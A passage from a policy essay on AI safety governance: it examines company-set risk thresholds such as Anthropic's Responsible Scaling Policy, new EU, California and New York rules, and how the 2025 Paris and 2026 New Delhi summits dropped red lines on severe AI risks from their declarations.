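The Seoul commitments would allow this, as long as OpenAI judged the remaining risk to be below its threshold. The threshold would restrict the product most customers get, but it would not keep the model off the market.

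A model that fits OpenAI's definition of Critical would, however, cross the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, because it could almost certainly cause serious financial losses on its own. The restrictions would not change this, just as the filter did not in the pathogen example, because the red line limits what a model is able to do. Under the Ditchley Park statement, OpenAI would have to shut down every copy, including the testers'.

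A red line on behaviour would be less restrictive. OpenAI could sell the public version if its filters never failed, which would be hard to achieve. The testers' version would need an explicit exception for people who defend computer systems.

There is a case for such an exception, and for having no red line on this ability at all, because defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. If a ban removed it from American products while a developer elsewhere kept it, defenders might be worse off, so the Beijing rule may not lead to a safer outcome. But under the Seoul commitments, OpenAI would make every decision in this example itself, even though the release could affect anyone with a computer. It wrote the definition of Critical, and it would also judge whether the model met it, choose the restrictions and decide whether they were enough.

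### The argument for delegation

The case for letting companies set thresholds has three premises.

1. Companies know their own systems better than anyone else does.
2. Thresholds have to change quickly, and companies can change them faster than governments can.
3. Outsiders can check afterwards whether a company's thresholds were sensible and whether it kept to them.

The first premise is largely true. Developers have access to a model months before anyone else, and they see how people try to misuse it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for dangerous weapons, so it activated stronger protections. An official with only public information would have struggled to make that decision.

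A company's engineers have expertise in what its models can do, but not in how much danger other people should have to accept, and their employer loses money if the answer is strict. Anthropic did act against its commercial interest with Claude Opus 4, but it described the cost of those protections as reasonable. It withdrew its promise for the higher levels, where the cost might have been enormous. Expertise is therefore a good reason to have companies run most of the tests, but not to let them choose the level of acceptable risk.

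The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. Parliaments don't revise laws that quickly, so if a law had adopted Anthropic's first threshold for autonomous replication, developers might still be paying for safeguards that the company no longer thinks necessary at that level.

A company can use the same freedom to loosen a limit just as its models approach it. Anthropic said openly that it chose to restructure its policy "before we reach these higher levels". Revising a policy openly is better than keeping the strict wording and interpreting it loosely, as a dishonest company would have done. That is a fair defence of Anthropic, but it does little to justify letting companies set their own limits as a general rule, because a limit that a company may revise as its models approach it doesn't restrain the company much.

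Tests go out of date within months, but an attack that kills thousands of people is as unacceptable now as it was in 2023. A government could set the harm to be prevented and the highest probability of it that it will accept, and let specialists update the tests. This would preserve most of the speed of updates. Somebody would still have to translate the level of risk into a test result, a problem that nobody at the OECD's session outside Paris could solve, and companies would have to do much of that work too.

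The third premise has the weakest record. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release, but three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A year later, Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges highly capable and the company has removed significant details from the public version. A yearly outside review covers the company's procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

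This may improve, as Anthropic says it is testing outside review and working to make it regular. But it also says no established organisations do this kind of work yet. Williams and Freund think the company could help create such organisations by promising to use them.

Better access for outsiders would leave two problems. A check after release comes too late for an open-weight model. The second problem arises if the company sets the threshold the model is checked against. An auditor can then establish whether the company kept its own rule. The auditor can also call the rule too lax, as Midas and METR's staff have done, but the company is free to disagree.

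Supporters of the argument rarely state its fourth premise, that a company will stop at its threshold even when its competitors do not. Anthropic has now said in writing that it will not promise this. The case for delegation therefore seems to fail for the most severe risks, where a company would lose the most by stopping. It holds up better for safeguards that a company can adopt even if its competitors do not, and these have been delegation's main success so far.

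A more modest defence is that governments had no thresholds of their own to offer in 2024, and company thresholds were better than none. This was a good reason to accept the Seoul commitments as a temporary measure, but it has become less convincing each year that governments have not written an alternative.

### What the new laws change

Since 2025, the European Union, California and New York have made rules about company safety frameworks. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, none of these rules sets a level of risk that a developer may not exceed.

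The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits companies' discretion the most. Companies that sign it must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must have a framework before putting a model on the market, and must divide each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The companies still define the tiers themselves. The code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the EU AI Act are binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets them.

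California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model passes one of its thresholds. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties go up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly identical. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

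These laws mostly leave companies to choose their own rules. They improve on the Seoul commitments, because governments now name some of the dangers, and in California a company that breaks its own published rules also breaks the law. But enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague or modest framework is easier to follow. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and uses the Responsible Scaling Policy for its voluntary commitments. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, it removed the promise to pause from that policy. Nothing in the law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, would have prevented this.

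China started with state approval of releases rather than company thresholds. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessments deal mainly with content, discrimination and similar matters. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and to require safety frameworks like those the three Chinese signatories promised in Seoul. Chinese companies would then write thresholds much as American ones do, but under a regulator that can already refuse a release.

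## Paris, 2025: from safety to opportunity

Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready for the Paris summit, and companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then. By the time the summit opened on 10 February 2025, its purpose had changed. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and divided the agenda into five subjects, and safety was part of one of them. The leaders' statement does not mention thresholds, red lines or any of the severe risks that ministers had named nine months earlier.

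### How a meeting's purpose filters proposals

Framing, in diplomacy, means choosing which question a meeting is supposed to answer. It matters for red lines because a host can use it to keep a proposed limit off the agenda without arguing against it. The host announces a purpose and divides it into tracks. Each track gets a working group, which attracts people who care about its subject, and the groups prepare most of what leaders later endorse. A proposal that fits no group needs a government willing to push for it separately. If no government does, the proposal disappears without anyone having to explain why.

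In their memo on the summit series, Velasco and colleagues distinguish a forum's scope, the range of issues it covers, from its mandate, its authority to deal with them. They think a clear scope helps a forum get results, and they partly credit it for the success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They write that Bletchley's narrow scope allowed concentrated work on the gravest risks but could look too negative. The wider French scope could bring in more people, but also a much larger group of technology companies and disputes that have little to do with the most capable models.

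### The French agenda

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained the new name in July 2024 on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that talk of safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and keeps people from being "on the front foot". She chose "action" because, after two summits, people wanted to see that governments were not "just meeting to meet". The Seoul summit had already left "safety" out of its official title, but nobody there had given a reason like hers for dropping the word.

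Bouverot also said there should be no "further voluntary commitments". The summit would take stock of the existing ones and move on to technical standards. She asked what a discussion of frontier models would mean for citizens around the world, and said she would prefer to talk about what AI can do for cancer detection, education and the climate.

The table compares the organisers' aims for the five tracks, set out in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, with what leaders eventually wrote.

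| Track | What the organisers wanted | What the leaders' statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | A global platform for shared data, open models and tools | A new platform and incubator |
| Future of work | Higher productivity with better jobs, and data on AI's effects | A network of observatories to study the job market |
| Innovation and culture | Faster adoption, respect for copyright, lower energy use | Support for innovation, and an observatory on AI's energy use |
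| Trust in AI | Scientific consensus, technical solutions and common safety standards | A short paragraph on trust and safety |
| Global governance | A shared framework that includes more countries | Renewed support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel |

Safety was part of the trust track. In the press kit, the organisers called trust a "prerequisite" for their main aim, public interest AI, so safety became a means of getting people to use the technology. More than 20 states took part in the track's discussions. Its remit still included "serious risks that could result from malicious use", so a government could have proposed a threshold for AI help with biological weapons there.

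The Paris summit was also meant to attract investment, and Euronews (2025) wrote that France had made it clear it was "open for business". France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion over the next few years, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a European total of €200 billion. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged three quarters of it, and the Commission would add the rest. Nobody had yet spent the money, but the French figure is more than forty times the roughly €2.5 billion that the press kit gives for spending under France's national AI strategy since 2018. On 11 February, while heads of state met at the Grand Palais, investors and businesses held their own day at Station F, a large start-up campus.

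### What leaders wrote about safety

Governments set out six priorities in the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The priorities range from closing digital divides to making AI sustainable, and one is that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Only one paragraph of the statement is about safety, and it has three sentences.

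In the first, governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the second, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on safety, and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In a diplomatic text, to "note" something is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. "Voluntary commitments" most naturally refers to the companies' promises. If it also covers the ministers' promise of thresholds, governments were noting their own promise in the week it fell due, without mentioning that they had not kept it.

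The word "risks" appears only once in the statement, in the third sentence. Governments would "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which means disinformation and similar problems, and would continue work on transparency. In the statement, they did not mention chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or the evasion of human oversight, and they did not use the words "threshold", "severe", "frontier" or "red line".

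Governments also left out the scientific report on AI safety they had commissioned at Bletchley, although they backed the planned UN scientific panel. They listed several forthcoming meetings, including ones in Kigali and Thailand, but no next summit in their own series. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end, so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

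### Who signed

The Canadian list has 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts differ slightly, and CSIS gives 61. On any count, the statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the first-time signatories, countries that had signed nothing at the earlier summits, were European. Only four were African (Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa), and only Uruguay was from Latin America. China signed, as it had at Bletchley but not in Seoul.

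Of the 27 countries whose ministers had promised in Seoul to identify thresholds, 21 signed the Paris text, which did not mention that promise. The six that did not sign were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Why Britain and the United States refused

A British government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government agreed with much of the text. But the spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on how the world should govern AI and did too little to answer the "harder questions" about national security. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the Americans, a Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US" and that the issue was "the balance between opportunity and security", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not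 reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

This could mean that the British government wanted firmer language on severe risks, but it is hard to be sure because it never explained what the harder questions were. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement Britain disagreed with. When a member of the House of Lords asked again in July, the minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the government's earlier answer almost word for word. As co-host of the Seoul summit, Britain was well placed to object that the thresholds were missing, but it did not include this among its stated reasons.

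The Law Gazette reported that the American government did not give its reasons. According to CSIS, the government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best evidence of its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit on 11 February.

"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance said near the start of his speech, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. His subject was "AI opportunity", and he thought that conferences like the Paris summit were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories. The Los Angeles Times'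 *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports that he also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. Von der Leyen spoke next, after Vance had left.

Vance treated safety and opportunity as in conflict, and for some rules they are. The European laws he criticised by name, on online content and data protection, apply to many ordinary products and cost companies money. A red line on help with biological weapons is much narrower and would affect almost nothing he wanted to build. But he also objected to an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", as the Law Gazette quotes him, and the scientists' case for red lines is precautionary, since they want governments to act before a disaster happens. He was also unlikely to want a joint limit with China. He told other governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant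 "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported.

### What the experts brought

Nearly 100 experts worked on the first full International AI Safety Report, which came out less than two weeks before the summit. They described ways general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or a loss of human control, but could not recommend limits. On 6 and 7 February, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new body that Stuart Russell helped found, held its first conference in Paris. The Future Society and others had asked the summit to turn the Seoul promises into concrete thresholds.

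These efforts mostly reached other experts. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of them on loss of control, and reported that Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, was "omnipresent" at them. Researchers and campaigners seemed to be holding "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit" while leaders talked about innovation. The French organisers cited the public consultation that The Future Society had helped to run as proof that their preparations were inclusive, but the leaders' statement did not reflect the consultation's request for clear thresholds.

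Even the planned review of company promises drew little public attention. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its safety framework at the summit, and they showed new products instead.

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged governments not to sign a statement it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on the company's website that the summit was a "missed opportunity". He said international discussions had to deal more fully with security risks, including weapons and the autonomy of powerful systems. He wanted governments to "enforce the transparency" of companies' safety plans and to make it easier for outsiders to measure the dangers.

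Amodei's demands were much milder than the scientists'. He asked governments to make companies disclose their plans, which Anthropic already did, but he did not ask them to set a limit. The first item on his list was that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. This matched Vance's position, but it was an awkward starting point for an agreement that would need to include China.

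### The organisers' defence

Bouverot had a reasonable answer to the charge that Paris neglected the Seoul promises. She agreed with her interviewer that a voluntary commitment means nobody is checking. Without a standard and public reporting of where each company stands against it, she said, "you just maybe trust people or you don't know". The later disputes over Google's and Anthropic's commitments support her point. Her plan could also have led to a threshold, since a technical standard can contain one. But leaders in Paris neither adopted a standard nor set a date for one.

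The case for wider participation is stronger. By the organisers' count, seven countries take part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 take part in none. Bouverot said that governments and civil society groups kept telling her they wanted computing power, data and practical training to use AI for their own purposes. A country that cannot build a frontier model gains little from a summit devoted to restraining the few companies that can, unless it fears what their models might do.

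The summit also started things that needed money and staff:

- The public interest platform is meant to support shared datasets, open tools and training. Its remit includes audit, so it could in principle pay for some outside checks on AI systems.
- A coalition on AI's environmental effects began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).
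- The organisers presented some 50 projects, chosen from a worldwide call, that use AI for goals such as health and development.

Some critics of the summit approved of its wider agenda. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp were sceptical about the "billion-dollar promises" but thought the debate on AI's sustainability had entered international politics for good. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from a focus on safety, although they too thought governments had wasted a chance to agree on rules.

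Governments could have done all this and still included limits. A pandemic that somebody starts with a model's help would also reach the 119 excluded countries, which have fewer means of coping with it. That is a reason to give them a say in where the limits lie.

### Why the purpose changed

Commentators have offered at least four explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The change of administration in Washington came too late to explain the new frame. Bouverot gave her reasons for the name on 19 July 2024, nearly four months before the American election, and said in the same interview that nobody knew who would win. Five days later, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) discussed France's "alternative vision". Vance's speech cannot have weakened the statement either, because the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure*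 (2025) records that EU governments approved it on 6 February, five days before he spoke. If American officials objected in private to "inclusive" and "sustainable", they failed to get the words removed, since both are in the statement's title. They may still have discouraged other governments from adding stronger language on safety in the last weeks. Their main effect probably came afterwards, when a return to the Seoul agenda would have needed American support.

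French industrial policy is the best-supported explanation for the summit's shift from safety to opportunity. The press kit devotes four pages to France's strengths as a place to invest, including its start-ups, its cheap nuclear electricity and a bill to speed up permits for data centres. Macron made the same pitch at the Grand Palais, saying the French had no need to "drill, baby, drill" because they could "plug, baby, plug". France, Germany and Italy had also tried to loosen the EU's AI Act during negotiations, for fear of harming the French developer Mistral AI and other European companies. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, connects this lobbying with the summit's new direction. Because France wanted to protect Mistral, it had little reason to host a debate on when developers should stop.

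France had shown some interest in safety, however. In May 2024 it issued a joint declaration with China that covered AI safety and existential risks, and in the week before the summit it announced its own equivalent of an AI safety institute. So industrial policy explains what the organisers emphasised better than it explains everything they left out.

Doubt about catastrophic risk helps to fill that gap. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot discussed the possibility that an AI system might escape human control and said there was "no evidence of that risk today". In the press kit she wrote of "a shift from science fiction to reality". Experts did disagree about loss of control, and a roundtable at Bletchley had concluded that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk. But the scientists wanted limits in place before a system could cross them, so the lack of current evidence did little to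 answer their argument. Doubt is also a poor explanation for how the summit treated the other severe risk, malicious use. The organisers themselves accepted that it could be serious, but leaders still did not mention weapons.

Demand for wider participation was real, although most of the evidence for it comes from the organisers. That demand explains the number of guests and the choice of India as co-chair. CSIS points out that Bletchley had about 100 guests from 30 countries and Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100, which made agreement much harder. This difficulty may have pushed the text towards statements that nobody would oppose. The larger attendance does not show that the new participants opposed limits, and the public consultation before the summit suggests they did not.

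On this evidence, the hosts shifted the focus from safety to opportunity mainly because they wanted Paris to promote French and European AI. They also wanted a larger meeting, and their doubts about loss of control made it easy to drop that subject. The new American government then made the change much harder to reverse.

### Did an opportunity agenda have to leave limits out?

The Seoul summit is good evidence that a focus on opportunity did not require giving up risk thresholds. Ministers there devoted more than half of the clauses in their statement to innovation and inclusivity and still promised thresholds, and nobody seems to have thought this contradictory. France and India, which hosted the next two summits, both signed the statement.

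Two differences between the summits help explain the results. In Seoul, the discussion of benefits mostly concerned advanced AI, so the same officials could deal with a model's uses and its dangers. The Paris agenda covered AI of every kind, and few of the people invited to discuss copyright or jobs had reason to bring up biological weapons. The second difference is that Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. It had built its own summit around safety and wanted to continue that work, whereas neither co-chair in Paris made the thresholds a priority.

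An agenda about opportunity can include limits if the host wants them. In his closing speech, Macron called for less red tape but said that regulation was needed for people to trust AI, according to DW. The trust track was open to discussing limits, and Bouverot's rule against new voluntary commitments still allowed governments to finish work they had already promised. But because the summit's focus had moved from safety to opportunity, a government had to bring up the thresholds on its own initiative, and there is no public record that any did.

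### The five questions

1. Does the text name the risk? Barely. Governments mentioned risks to information integrity, but none of the severe risks from Bletchley or Seoul.
2. Does it promise a limit? No. They promised to keep addressing those risks and to continue work on transparency.
3. Does it state the limit? No.
4. Does it oblige anyone to keep the limit? No. Governments only noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits.
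5. Does it provide for checking? No. The planned observatories would track energy use and jobs, and nobody was asked to find out whether companies or governments had kept their Seoul promises.

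## New Delhi, 2026: the declaration and the sessions on red lines

The declaration from the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which came out on 21 February 2026, has no sentence about AI's risks, whereas governments had written one in Paris a year earlier. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. On 18 February, however, two meetings in the city were about red lines, and the speakers included officials from several governments.

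### Discussed and adopted

Getting a subject discussed at a summit is fairly easy. An organisation needs speakers and either a slot on the programme or a room in a nearby hotel. Officials who join the panel can speak without committing their governments to anything. Getting the subject into the declaration is much harder, because every government that endorses the declaration has to accept every sentence in it. The list of "more ambitious policies" that the British chair published at Bletchley fell between discussion and adoption, because participants had raised the policies without agreeing on them.

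Adoption was even harder in New Delhi because the declaration's wording was almost settled eight days before the meetings on red lines. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels sent to national delegations on 10 February. It lacks the list of endorsers, but otherwise differs from the final text only in a few corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation. A speaker at the meetings could have changed the wording only by persuading a government to reopen the negotiations.

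### What governments wrote

The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras. Each theme had a working group before the summit, and in the declaration governments mention what each group produced.

| Theme | What the working group produced | What governments do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources | "Take note of" it |
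| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses that worked | "Take note of" it |
| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a platform for tools, benchmarks and good practice | "Recognize the development of" it |
| Science | A network of research institutions | "Take note of" it |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "Take note of" its development |
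| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a workforce playbook | "Take note of" both |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI, and an infrastructure playbook | "Recognize" that the principles would guide them, and "take note of" the playbook |

Governments noted most of their own working groups' results without endorsing them, as they had done in Paris with the Seoul commitments. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter on access (first row). More than three times as many endorsed the declaration that takes note of it. So a government could sign the declaration without accepting even a non-binding charter on the subject the summit emphasised most.

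The charter is also "voluntary", a word governments used ten times in a short text, along with "non-binding" three times. Some accounts of the summit make the result sound firmer than it is. *The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes the charter as "committing nations to expand affordable access", but no government made that commitment by endorsing the declaration.

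A limit on AI would have belonged under the declaration's third theme, secure and trusted AI. Under that theme, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They came closest to naming a danger when they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A generous reading of "security aspects" would include help with biological weapons, but the phrase could just as well mean protecting a hospital's software from hackers, and the wording did not require governments to decide which they meant.

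Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, so governments had a recent description of the dangers to draw on. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the report discusses dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments. Governments had commissioned the series at Bletchley, but they left it out of the New Delhi declaration, as they had in Paris.

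The word "safe" seems to have disappeared during the preparations. The working group was called Safe and Trusted AI, and Singh and colleagues report that it proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluation. In the declaration, the theme became "Secure and Trusted AI" and what appears to be the same platform became the "Trusted AI Commons". By their count, references to AI safety fell from 15 in the Bletchley Declaration to 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The British and American safety institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, so "secure" may have been the easiest word for those two governments to accept.

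### Who endorsed it

By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The ministry's list has since grown to 92 entries: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues, writing at the end of April, counted 92 countries plus the two organisations, apparently counting the organisations twice.

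The United States and China both endorsed the text, so their names appeared together under a main summit declaration for the first time since Bletchley. Britain, which like the United States had refused to sign in Paris, also endorsed it. So did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had promised in Seoul to identify thresholds, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse the text.

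The shared endorsement did not mean that relations had improved. On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and minerals. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes the alliance as a way to counter China's AI efforts.

### What companies promised in 2024 and in 2026

On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen companies signed, according to Singh and colleagues. Of the eleven that The Asia Group names, seven had also signed the Seoul commitments (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and the other four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket).

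| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies publish | A safety framework with thresholds for severe risks | Anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their models |
| What they test | Whether a model poses severe risks | How well a model works in different languages and cultures |
| When they stop | If no safeguard can keep the risk below their own threshold | The commitments do not cover this |
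| Deadline | The Paris summit | The next summit, for the usage data |
| How outsiders learn of progress | Companies publish their frameworks and explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | Probably through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme run by the OECD |

The new commitments did not cancel the earlier ones, and a company can keep both. But neither new commitment covers the safety frameworks that eight Seoul signatories still had not published. The New Delhi text also did not prevent Anthropic from removing the promise to pause from its safety policy five days after the announcement.

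The usage data have a different purpose from the Seoul frameworks. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes the aim as providing evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", which should help governments gain the benefits while "mitigating risks associated with technological change". Those risks are mostly economic. Aggregated statistics could show a labour ministry which occupations use AI, but they would be unlikely to reveal the few people who ask a model for help with a pathogen.

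The commitment on languages also matters for safety. The filter in the earlier pathogen example blocks 99 in 100 dangerous requests, but if the developer measured that rate in English, the filter may block far fewer in a language that few of its testers speak. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues write in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026) that many widely spoken languages appear in only one set of tests, and that few tests check usefulness or safety in the setting where people will use the system. Translating an English test does not solve this. A translated set of health questions, for instance, may miss what Indian users want to know about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in the West.

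Bhatia and colleagues call the commitment a "massive step forward" but fear that companies will treat it as a formality. They want independent evaluators and published results. Under the commitment as The Asia Group describes it, a company could test whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Odia without ever checking whether its safeguards work in that language.

Stuart Russell, one of the conveners of the scientists' dialogues, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people in the corridors had talked about dangers such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official texts left them out.

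### The panel on enforcing red lines

One of these discussions was on the summit's own programme. On 18 February the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held a panel called "Towards Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines" at Bharat Mandapam, the main venue. According to IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* (2026), governments and experts discussed agreement on unacceptable risks and ways to enforce it.

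The fullest written account seems to be a few paragraphs in *THE TALK* (2026), a daily bulletin from CUTS, an Indian policy group. CUTS lists two government officials on the panel, Guilherme Fitzgibbon Alves Pereira of Brazil's foreign ministry and Marielle Mumenthaler of Switzerland's. It reports that Brazil stressed regulating each sector according to its own conditions, and that Switzerland wanted to turn high-level principles into concrete, enforceable mechanisms. It also reports that Kenya spoke about inequality and the small part poorer countries play in AI governance, although its list of panellists includes no Kenyan official.

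None of this shows support for a particular red line. Brazil's approach fits poorly with one, because a ban on autonomous replication, for example, would have to cover a model regardless of which industry used it. The Swiss position is more promising, but a government can want enforceable rules and still prefer thresholds or reporting duties to prohibitions.

CUTS describes a "key consensus" that red lines must be "measurable, adaptive, and inclusive", and that work should continue through the United Nations even if a single global treaty is a long way off. It is unclear whether the two diplomats shared this view or only the campaigners and researchers beside them did. The scientists had been asking for measurable limits since Beijing. "Adaptive" is harder to interpret. It could mean that experts update the tests as models change, which fits a red line well, or that the limit itself may move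 as safeguards improve, which would make it a threshold rather than a red line.

The speakers also contrasted catastrophes with harms that build up slowly, such as the erosion of democracy or overreliance on automated systems. Prohibitions suit catastrophes better. It is hard to identify when a society begins to rely on AI too much, so a regulator would struggle to say that anyone had crossed a red line.

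### The workshop at the Imperial Hotel

The other meeting that day was an invitation-only workshop, "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks", at a hotel outside the summit venue. It was part of AI Safety Connect Day, a side event for which Globethics (2026) expected about 250 people. The workshop shared its name with the closed session of experts in December 2025 and also built on the Global Call. The Future Society and its partners wanted to examine "where AI red lines are already forming" and how governments could turn them into global mechanisms.

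The programme lists these public officials and politicians:

- Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's technology ambassador
- Guilherme Fitzgibbon Alves Pereira, the Brazilian diplomat from the Ada Lovelace Institute's panel
- Akiko Murakami, executive director of Japan's AI safety institute
- Wan Sie Lee, who directs AI governance and safety at Singapore's media and technology regulator
- Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament

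There appears to be no public record of what any of them said. The list shows whom the organisers could interest in the subject, but an official may attend such a workshop to object to a proposal, or just to learn what campaigners are planning. Benifei, as one member of a parliament, could not speak for the European Union. Brazil's example is a good reason not to treat attendance as support. Its diplomat was on both programmes, yet according to the one published report, Brazil stressed sectoral rules. A few days later, Denmark, Brazil, Japan, Singapore and the European Union all endorsed a declaration that set no limits.

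### What ministers said about safety

A session on 20 February offers better evidence of official opinion. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) provides a summary and transcript. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said small states cannot dictate the rules for systems built elsewhere but can turn scientific findings into policy. She compared this with aviation, where authorities decide how far apart aircraft must be on a runway only after research, testing and simulation. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, said standards have no effect without an agency that can enforce them. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, put transparency and AI incident reporting first, and thought occasional pauses for testing might be needed.

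Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, was the only speaker who called for a general slowdown, according to the summary. He thought a prohibition on superintelligent AI was feasible if scientists and the public supported it. When the moderator then asked what should happen over the next twelve months, Teo, Deo and Cormann did not ask for a limit. Teo wanted an updated research agenda and better testing tools, Deo wanted lasting institutions, and Cormann wanted faster progress in every area.

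Teo's comparison helps to explain why. Authorities set a threshold such as a runway distance once they have good data, and she was describing the work that comes before that. The scientists behind the red lines want governments to prohibit some things before the data are complete. Both approaches need testers, agencies and incident reports, so officials could support all of these without taking a position on whether to forbid anything.

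Partnership on AI's *Monitoring AI Agents at Scale* (2026) announced a session for the same day on how "threshold-based safety frameworks" could speed up oversight. The session drew on work by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, so the thresholds came from the industry.

### India's reasons

DT Next reported that Vaishnaw presented the company commitments as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance" in which fairness and practical results would count alongside innovation. The hosts wanted to move the discussion from building the most capable models to using AI in places it had not yet reached.

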